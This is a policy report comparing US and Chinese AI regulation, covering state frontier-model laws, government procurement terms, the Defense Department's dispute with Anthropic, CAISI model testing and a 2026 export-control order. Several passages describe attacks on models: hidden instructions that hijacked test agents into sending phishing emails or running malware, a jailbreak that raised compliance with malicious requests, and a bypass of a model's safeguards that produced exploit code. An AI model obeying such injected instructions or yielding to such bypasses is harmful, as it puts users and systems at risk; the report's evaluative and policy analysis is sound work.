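| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Detailed rules | No general power for any agency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
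| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The RAISE Act's original penalties were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* (2026). The amendments lowered these penalties but also created a new office, which has the authority to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk, a law firm, adds that developers will have to file disclosures with the state.

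New York's rulemaking power could matter more than the size of the fines. California needs a new statute to specify what a good framework contains, while New York's regulators can probably specify much of it by rule. They could not lawfully change the statute's definitions, including that of a reportable incident, which is one of the statute's weakest parts.

Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois (in SB 315) define a critical safety incident in identical words. The shared wording makes compliance cheaper for companies, which can prepare nearly the same documents for all three states. It also means that an event like the Hugging Face breach could go unreported in all three. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and letting agencies adjust the list of reportable incidents as they learn.

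### How voluntary NIST guidance gains legal weight

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework describes how an organization should assign responsibility for AI risks and identify, measure and deal with them. States can give it legal effect by using it to judge compliance with a duty under state law or by offering legal protection to companies that follow it.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care against discrimination. Officials would have judged the risk management programs of companies using AI partly against the NIST framework. A company that found and fixed a violation could also have defended itself by showing that it followed the framework.

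Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. The legislature postponed its start to June 30, 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and a delay to the EU's AI Act. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator behind both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

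The replacement law covers "automated decision-making technology". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes transparency and documentation duties, and new consumer rights, where such tools materially influence important decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026) reports that the law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, and that the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, though a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. Removing the duty of care took away most of the NIST framework's legal weight in Colorado.

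Texas gives companies a legal defense for following an AI risk management framework but does not require them to follow one. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, discriminate unlawfully or produce child sexual abuse images. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before seeking penalties, which can reach $200,000 in the worst cases. A company avoids liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognized framework.

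The defense is less useful than it appears because the Texas prohibitions require intent, and a company that intends to discriminate is unlikely to learn of it through an internal review. The clause may have more effect by persuading cautious legal departments that following NIST's guidance is the safe choice. It also refers to the latest version of the profile, so a revision by NIST changes the terms of the defense without a vote in the Texas legislature. The White House's plan to remove certain subjects from NIST's framework could therefore affect companies in Texas if NIST revised the profile in the same way.

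SB 53 contains a stronger mechanism, which lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as California's own rules. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, but a developer that makes this choice and fails to comply with the document violates SB 53 and faces state penalties. Federal guidance that is not legally binding could therefore become enforceable against any large developer that chose to follow it. For other national standards, SB 53 requires only that a developer's framework describe the developer's approach to incorporating them.

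### Shenzhen, Shanghai and newer local rules

Shenzhen's local legislature adopted an AI regulation on August 30, 2022, and Shanghai's did so on September 22. Both titles contain the word "promote", and most of their articles are instructions to city departments to support research, open up public data, build computing capacity and find uses for local products.

The safety provisions are brief. Both cities sort AI products by risk. Shanghai's regulation calls for a list of high-risk products and a compliance review for those on it. Lower-risk products need only disclosure beforehand and checks afterward. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk uses. Neither regulation specifies which products are high-risk, so a company cannot tell from the regulation alone whether it needs a review. Both cities also set up AI ethics committees, which are mostly advisory.

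Other provisions relax the rules. Shenzhen allows companies to test low-risk products that no national or local standard covers, provided they meet international standards. Shanghai tells its departments to list minor violations that they will not punish. Shenzhen bans AI products that endanger national security, invade privacy or discriminate, but national laws already forbid most of this and set the penalties. The new safety commitments in the two regulations resemble plan statements more than legal duties.

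Later local laws are more specialized. Hangzhou's regulation on robots with embodied AI, in force since May 2025, again mainly promotes the industry. Rules on self-driving cars are much firmer. Under a Shenzhen regulation of August 2022, a car with automated driving functions may use the roads only if it appears in a national or city product catalogue and the police have registered it. The regulation also sets out who is liable after an accident, including when nobody is driving. Beijing's regulation on autonomous vehicles followed in April 2025. A city government can write such rules because it controls its roads and its police can stop a car. Chatbots are harder for a city to regulate because they have users in every province.

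China's central authorities limit what local AI rules can do. Shanghai, for example, could not exempt a local company's public chatbot from CAC's filing system. A local regulation may not contradict national law, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can annul one that does. Local legislatures cannot create crimes, authorize detention as a penalty or allow officials to revoke a business license. If national law already sets a penalty for an offense, local penalties must stay within its range.

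Shenzhen has more freedom to make its own laws than most Chinese cities. As a special economic zone, it has had the power since 1992 to adapt some national laws to local needs. In October 2020 the central leadership published a reform plan that encouraged the city to use this power in fields including AI and driverless cars, so its 2022 regulations were experiments that Beijing had invited.

### Local power in the two countries

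An American state can legislate on any subject within its general powers unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents it, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. So Wiener and Hochul did not have to persuade the White House, which wanted fewer state rules. A Chinese city, by contrast, needs authorization to go beyond central policy.

This explains why the strictest local duties differ so much. California's apply to some of the world's most valuable companies and to dangers that federal law mostly doesn't cover, while Shenzhen's apply to cars, a field in which the central government asked for trials. Chinese provincial offices also play a large role in regulating chatbots, but they do so by carrying out reviews and enforcement under national measures.

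New York and Illinois copied California's definitions without any federal instruction, while a successful Chinese pilot can become a national standard that applies everywhere at once. Chinese companies therefore face binding rules that vary less between provinces. However, city officials who notice a danger before the central government does have little power to act on it alone.

State autonomy has its own weakness. In Colorado, federal pressure helped bring about the repeal of a duty before Congress had passed anything. California's SB 53 bars the state's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

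## Conditions that governments set when they buy AI

US federal agencies can write duties into their contracts for AI, even when the supplier is a company that no AI law regulates. Chinese agencies can do the same with their suppliers. Purchasing is quicker than legislation because an agency already has the power to choose what it buys. Agencies can also use that power against safety measures, as the Defense Department did in 2026 when it tried to remove limits that Anthropic had placed on its models.

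### How a contract binds a company

An agency puts its terms in the solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid, and the winning company accepts them by signing. If the company breaks a term, the agency can demand a correction, withhold payment or end the contract. A company that knowingly bills the government while hiding a serious breach also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud statute that allows triple damages. Main contractors often have to copy the terms into their subcontracts, so a model developer may have to meet them even if it never deals directly with the government.

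A company can avoid these conditions by not selling to the government, so even a strict purchase term counts as a condition of access, step three on the scale.

For most U.S. federal agencies, the common terms for buying AI start with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls the Biden and Trump memoranda "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures an agency can carry out.

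### The order on ideological bias

The White House plan of July 2025 recommended that the government buy only from developers whose models are free from "top-down ideological bias". The president acted on this recommendation faster than on most of the others, signing an order the same day. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

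The order gave OMB 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the principles. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance three weeks after the deadline. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), set the contract requirements, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, began drafting a standard clause.

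| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 23, 2025 | White House publishes its plan; Trump signs the order |
| December 11, 2025 | OMB memorandum; new solicitations for language models must include the principles |
| March 6, 2026 | GSA publishes a first draft of its clause |
| March 11, 2026 | Deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies |
| June 17, 2026 | GSA publishes a revised draft |
| August 3, 2026 | Deadline for comments on the revised draft |
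| December 11, 2027 | OMB memorandum expires unless the director extends it |

Every vendor of a language model must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. A model card typically describes the training process, the risks the developer found and the model's test scores. An agency can ask for more, including the hidden instructions that steer the model, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules.

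Suppose a reseller offers the Department of Education a chatbot that answers questions about student loans. The reseller obtains the four items from the developer. Since the chatbot will talk to the public, the department also asks for the bias tests. Six months later, users complain that the chatbot lectures them about politics. The department tells the reseller to fix the problem, and if the reseller refuses, the department can end the contract for default. The order also requires agencies to charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

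Vought recommended that agencies describe the requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. The word makes it easier to end a contract. It could also help the government in a fraud case, because the False Claims Act covers only falsehoods that are material to payment.

The terms are much less demanding than they first appear. Vendors do not have to reach a set score, whereas China's chatbot standard sets a 90 percent pass mark for answers. The order told OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their choices in documents such as the model's instructions. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to add the terms to an older contract only where practicable, and at the latest before they extend it. A three-year contract signed in November 2025 with no option to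 extend could therefore outlast the memorandum without including the terms.

The terms are also optional for national security systems, and they don't apply to models that an agency downloads under a free open-source license or to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. GSA's revised clause would narrow their coverage further by exempting language models embedded in common commercial products, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. It would also pass duties down to subcontractors and forbid developers to train on government data.

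GSA's clause was still a proposal when comments closed. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins expected it to impose "substantial obligations" on contractors that process government data through language models (*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The bias requirement does not depend on the clause, because agencies have had to include their own terms since December 2025. The commitment is at step three.

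Few of these purchasing conditions concern dangerous capabilities. Their main safety benefit is indirect, since a civilian agency now receives a document listing a model's known risks before buying it.

### Testing and human oversight in federal agencies

OMB had already issued two broader memoranda on April 3, 2025, which replaced the Biden administration's versions. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) covers how agencies use AI, and the other memorandum covers how they buy it. The White House (2025) presented them mainly as a way to speed up adoption, and the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for the government's slow progress.

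The first memorandum contains the strictest federal safety rules for everyday AI. They apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Examples include deciding who receives a benefit or controlling a safety system. Before relying on such a tool, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. Once the tool is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and ensure that a person can intervene. People harmed by a decision should have a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to adopt these practices and must stop any high-impact use that does not meet them.

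An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular tool. The officer must explain in writing why following the rule would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year. Agencies must also publish a summary of their waivers, so outsiders can see that an agency waived a requirement. The agency itself decides whether its reasons are good enough. Someone who loses benefits because of a faulty tool cannot sue to enforce the memorandum, although other laws may help.

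The memorandum on buying AI requires agencies to forbid vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without explicit consent. Agencies should also avoid depending on a single supplier and prefer AI developed in the United States. The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued in or after autumn 2025.

The practices for high-impact uses have an unusual place on the scale. They are mandatory for agencies, and OMB can press an agency to comply, but no public body can fine an agency or a company for ignoring them. They affect vendors only as a condition of access, because an agency that must test a tool needs the vendor's cooperation.

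The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Without such records, a contracting officer who discovers that a vendor's test results were useless has no regular way to warn the next officer. A requirement to obtain documents is also less useful if nobody checks them against how the product worked.

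### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its buying power to remove safety limits. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had supplied defense and intelligence agencies since 2024 and won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this policy as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block prohibited uses.

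In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

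Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. That afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours.

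The department's argument about authority is reasonable. Elected leaders and their appointees answer for military decisions, and Hegseth objected to giving a supplier a "veto" over them. According to a senior official, Anthropic had suggested that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits, which would be hard to accept during a battle. This is a reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why a company that makes army uniforms should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

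Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on August 27, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. There was little evidence of a real threat. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior defense official wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government was also discussing cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

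The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work.

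The two judges were partly concerned with different dangers. Lin found that Anthropic has no access to installed models, which addresses the fear of a remote shutdown. This does not fully address the fear that the company might build limits into a future model, since each new version comes from Anthropic. The department and its cloud providers test every version before using it, but tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations.

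On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

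Anthropic won in California, but the ruling did not protect its safety limits. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and her ruling leaves agencies able to end their contracts lawfully. The "any lawful use" provision is therefore a condition of access at step three, and it requires vendors to give up safeguards. A vendor that refuses can lose far more than the contract. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the value of the July 2025 agreement. Other AI companies now know how much they could lose by refusing publicly, even if the courts eventually rule that the government went too far.

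### Large models in Chinese government offices

Chinese government offices rushed to adopt large models in early 2025, after the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. CAC and the NDRC responded on October 10, 2025, with guidelines on deploying large models in government work (政务领域人工智能大模型部署应用指引). The guidelines suggest 13 uses, from answering citizens' questions and drafting documents to disaster warnings. They treat the model as an assistant to officials, warn about false answers, and tell offices to keep state secrets out of systems not approved to handle them. They also say counties should normally reuse models and computing power from higher levels of government instead of building their own.

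These guidelines are written for officials and contain no fines for suppliers. They resemble OMB's memorandum on high-impact uses, but focus more on waste and secrecy and less on a citizen's right to challenge a decision. They are at step two of the scale.

An agency that buys a chatbot to answer the public needs a service that has passed CAC's filing system, or a registered app built on a filed model, because the 2023 interim measures cover such chatbots. The measures do not cover an assistant that only officials use, but an agency can still require a filing number in its tender. A cautious official has good reason to do so, since the filing shows that CAC has already tested the model.

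TC260 has also written security specifications for large models used in government. These bind a supplier only if a tender or contract cites them. The table separates what the law requires from what an agency may choose to require.

| Condition | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Filed or registered service for a public chatbot | Mandatory under the interim measures |
| Filed model for an internal assistant | Up to the agency's tender |
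| October 2025 guidelines | Guidance to officials |
| TC260's specifications for government use | Voluntary unless a contract cites them |
| No state secrets on unapproved systems | Mandatory under the state secrets law |
| Preference for domestic products | Mandatory under the Government Procurement Law, with exceptions |

China's preference for domestic products has a firmer legal basis than its other purchasing conditions. The Government Procurement Law has required agencies to buy Chinese goods and services since 2003, unless they are unavailable on reasonable terms or the agency will use them abroad. Since January 1, 2026, agencies have also deducted 20 percent from the price of products made in China when comparing them with foreign ones. If a Chinese server costs 1.1 million yuan and a foreign one costs 1 million, the agency treats the Chinese server as costing 880,000.

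The preference matters more for hardware than for models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China and an agency would choose a Chinese model anyway. For computers and servers, purchasing standards that the finance and industry ministries issued in December 2023 steer agencies toward processors and operating systems that have passed a state security evaluation. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that the policy would push Intel and AMD chips out of government computers. These conditions protect China's supply chain, and none of them is a test of whether a model is safe.

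### Chinese models in American contract work

The United States is moving toward a similar preference. The first draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. The June revision replaced some of the draft's sourcing requirements with a duty to "maximize" the use of language models from companies incorporated in the United States. Under that duty, a contractor could still use a Chinese model if it had a good reason.

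In a report of November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using such models, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs consider the growing use of these models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They also want the government to support American open models.

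A company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers does not have to send data to China, so the strongest reasons for a ban are hidden flaws in the model and dependence on Chinese developers for the next version. A ban would also be harder to enforce than the domestic preference on hardware, because an inspector can read the label on a server, while a contractor may not know which model a rented coding tool uses. OMB's December 2025 memorandum already lets agencies ask vendors about training or development outside the United States, but it does not cover tools that contractors use incidentally.

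The recommendation has no legal force. Congress could write it into a statute, or agencies could move it from step one to step three without a new law by adding it to their contract terms. Either route would affect companies that sell to the government, but the rest of the American market could still use Chinese models.

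## US government testing of new models and the June 2026 export-control order

Purchasing conditions apply only to companies that want to sell to the government, but federal officials have also tried to examine the most capable models before release, regardless of who will buy them. The United States has no general law on frontier models, so officials have relied on older statutes and on the companies' cooperation. In June 2026 they used one of those statutes to take two commercial models off the market worldwide for more than two weeks.

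### The reporting duty of 2023

In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make AI companies report on their most powerful models. The order's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government question companies about industries that matter to defense. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

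The duty covered general-purpose models that could seriously help someone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or that could escape human control by deceiving people. Until the Commerce Department set a technical definition, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel these reports, which puts the duty at step four of the scale.

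That September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports routine. A company that had trained a model above 10^26 operations in the past quarter, or planned to within six months, would notify BIS and then have 30 days to answer its questions. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The rule would have required only reporting, so a developer could have reported an alarming test result and legally released the model the next day.

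Critics objected that Congress had written the act to secure wartime production, not to supervise software. No court ruled on the objection, because Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, recalls that Trump counted sharing test results among Biden's most "radical practices". The federal duty had lasted about a year, and BIS's unfinished rule never took effect. California's SB 53 now uses the order's compute threshold.

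### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Testing continued after the reporting duty ended because it rested on agreements with the companies. Commerce had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback, joined soon afterward to lead its safety work. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute that year, whereas Britain had started its equivalent with £100 million.

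In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. No law let the institute stop a release, even if a model did badly in its tests.

Kelly left in February 2025, and on June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Under its new mandate, CAISI focuses on demonstrable risks, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and serves as the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. It is also supposed to assess foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and defend American companies against foreign rules that the department considers burdensome.

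CAISI kept the institute's main method but covers only part of its subject matter. Neither body has had the power to make companies submit models or to punish companies that ignored its findings.

### Two evaluations

One of the institute's first published tests, from December 2024, covered OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. American and British government testers examined it in three areas: cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. For the cyber part, the Americans gave o1 a virtual computer with hacking tools and 40 public challenges from security competitions, in which the solver has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden string of text. o1 solved 18 of the challenges (45 percent), while the best of the older models solved 14 (35 percent). Three of o1's successes were cryptography problems that none of the other models had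 solved.

A lead of four challenges out of 40 could be partly luck, and the testers called their findings preliminary because they had limited time. No decision depended on the findings, which came out about two weeks after OpenAI put o1 on sale.

CAISI needed no agreement to test DeepSeek, because the Chinese company publishes its models' weights. In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. To measure hijacking, the testers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read during an ordinary task, then counted how often the agent followed them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed them 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or downloaded and ran malware.

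The testers also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek model then complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, as called for in the White House plan.

The evaluation is useful to a careful buyer but imposes no duty on anyone, so an American hospital could read it and install DeepSeek the next day.

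### The Action Plan after one year

CAISI has kept publishing evaluations. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, lists evaluations of two more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also lists a preliminary assessment of a third model's hacking ability, that of Kimi K3, which CAISI carried out with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Wilson Center concludes that CAISI now has a working evaluation program and has moved beyond single reports.

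This is part of a wider audit of the White House plan as of August 27, 2026. The auditors counted progress only if the public could verify it.

| Status of the recommendation | Number | Share of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, with a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

An administrative output is something an agency can produce by itself, such as a request for comments, a grant announcement, a task force or a published evaluation. Examples include the Labor Department's AI Literacy Framework and a first NIST draft on the security of AI data centers. An agency can therefore complete a recommendation without any company having to change what it does. A binding requirement needs a named party and a consequence, but the audit covered neither, so its figures measure agency activity. A recommendation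 in the "completed" row may still be at step one or two of the scale used here.

Agencies may have acted on parts of the third of the plan in the audit's last row, since some of the national security work may be secret. Still, outsiders cannot hold an agency to a commitment if they cannot see whether it has acted.

The auditors' most telling finding about CAISI is that they saw no public sign of how agencies use its results when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure. They suggest that confusion in the industry about what benchmarks mean could explain this. A simpler explanation is that no rule requires agencies to use the results. In China, by contrast, a service that fails the official tests gets no filing number.

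### The June order on access before release

In the spring of 2026, officials began to want more than reports. Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, started the process that led to a new executive order, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Most of it concerns defending government networks, but Section 3 covers new models and gave agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure.

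1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets the definition of a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
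4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public release may be later still. The test covers only hacking, whereas Biden's reporting duty also covered biological weapons and loss of control. The order does not mention CAISI, the office with the best public record of testing models. Commerce is consulted on the design of the procedure, through the director of NIST, but the order does not list it among those the NSA director consults when designating a model. CAISI therefore has no assured part in the main decision.

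Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads this as a rejection of a drug-style regulator for AI. It also says that a mandatory system would first need a government benchmark of dangerous ability, and it considers the order a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's. On paper, the procedure is at step two of the scale at most, since a company that does not take part faces no penalty.

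### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners for defensive security work under a program called Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter, signed by Lutnick, required an individual license before the company shared either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said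 it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce imposes the license requirement; Anthropic shuts off both models |
| June 26 | Commerce lets listed organizations use Mythos 5; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 for a small group only |
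| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the license requirement |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |
| July 8 | Axios reports that OpenAI may release GPT-5.6 widely |
| October 30 | The White House cyber office refuses to release the voluntary framework |

The government and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the export-control order. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and the government's, which David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave. Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort.

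Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

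Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, so its word alone should not settle the matter. But other researchers can check its claim by running the same prompts on the same public models. The government published no evidence for its version. If Anthropic's result holds, taking Fable 5 away from the public did little to keep this ability from an attacker, who could have used another model.

### The legal power behind it

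The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations BIS issues under it. BIS can send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter saying it now needs a license for certain exports. The letter takes effect without public notice. BIS has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the breadth of the June 2026 letter as unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in every country.

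It was also the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. The Biden administration had written a rule to control the export of some model weights, but Trump's BIS rescinded it in May 2025, saying it would have stifled innovation.

Bloomberg published the June 12 letter four days after Anthropic received it. The letter cites two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines both. One is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter nevertheless applied equally to users outside those countries with no intelligence role, such as a nurse in Canada, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other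 provision is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is harder to say whether using a chatbot is an "export" at all. When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on a server. The regulations treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But BIS has written that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rule on releases also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can work back from it to source code.

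Commerce's best reply is that enough access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a rival can distill it by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay finds the reply weak, because technology can also be extracted from object code, slowly and laboriously, and that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release.

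Rozenshtein takes the government's case more seriously and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, so some of a model's answers could count. That theory would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all access only if Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Its supporters evidently thought that existing law did not cover such use.

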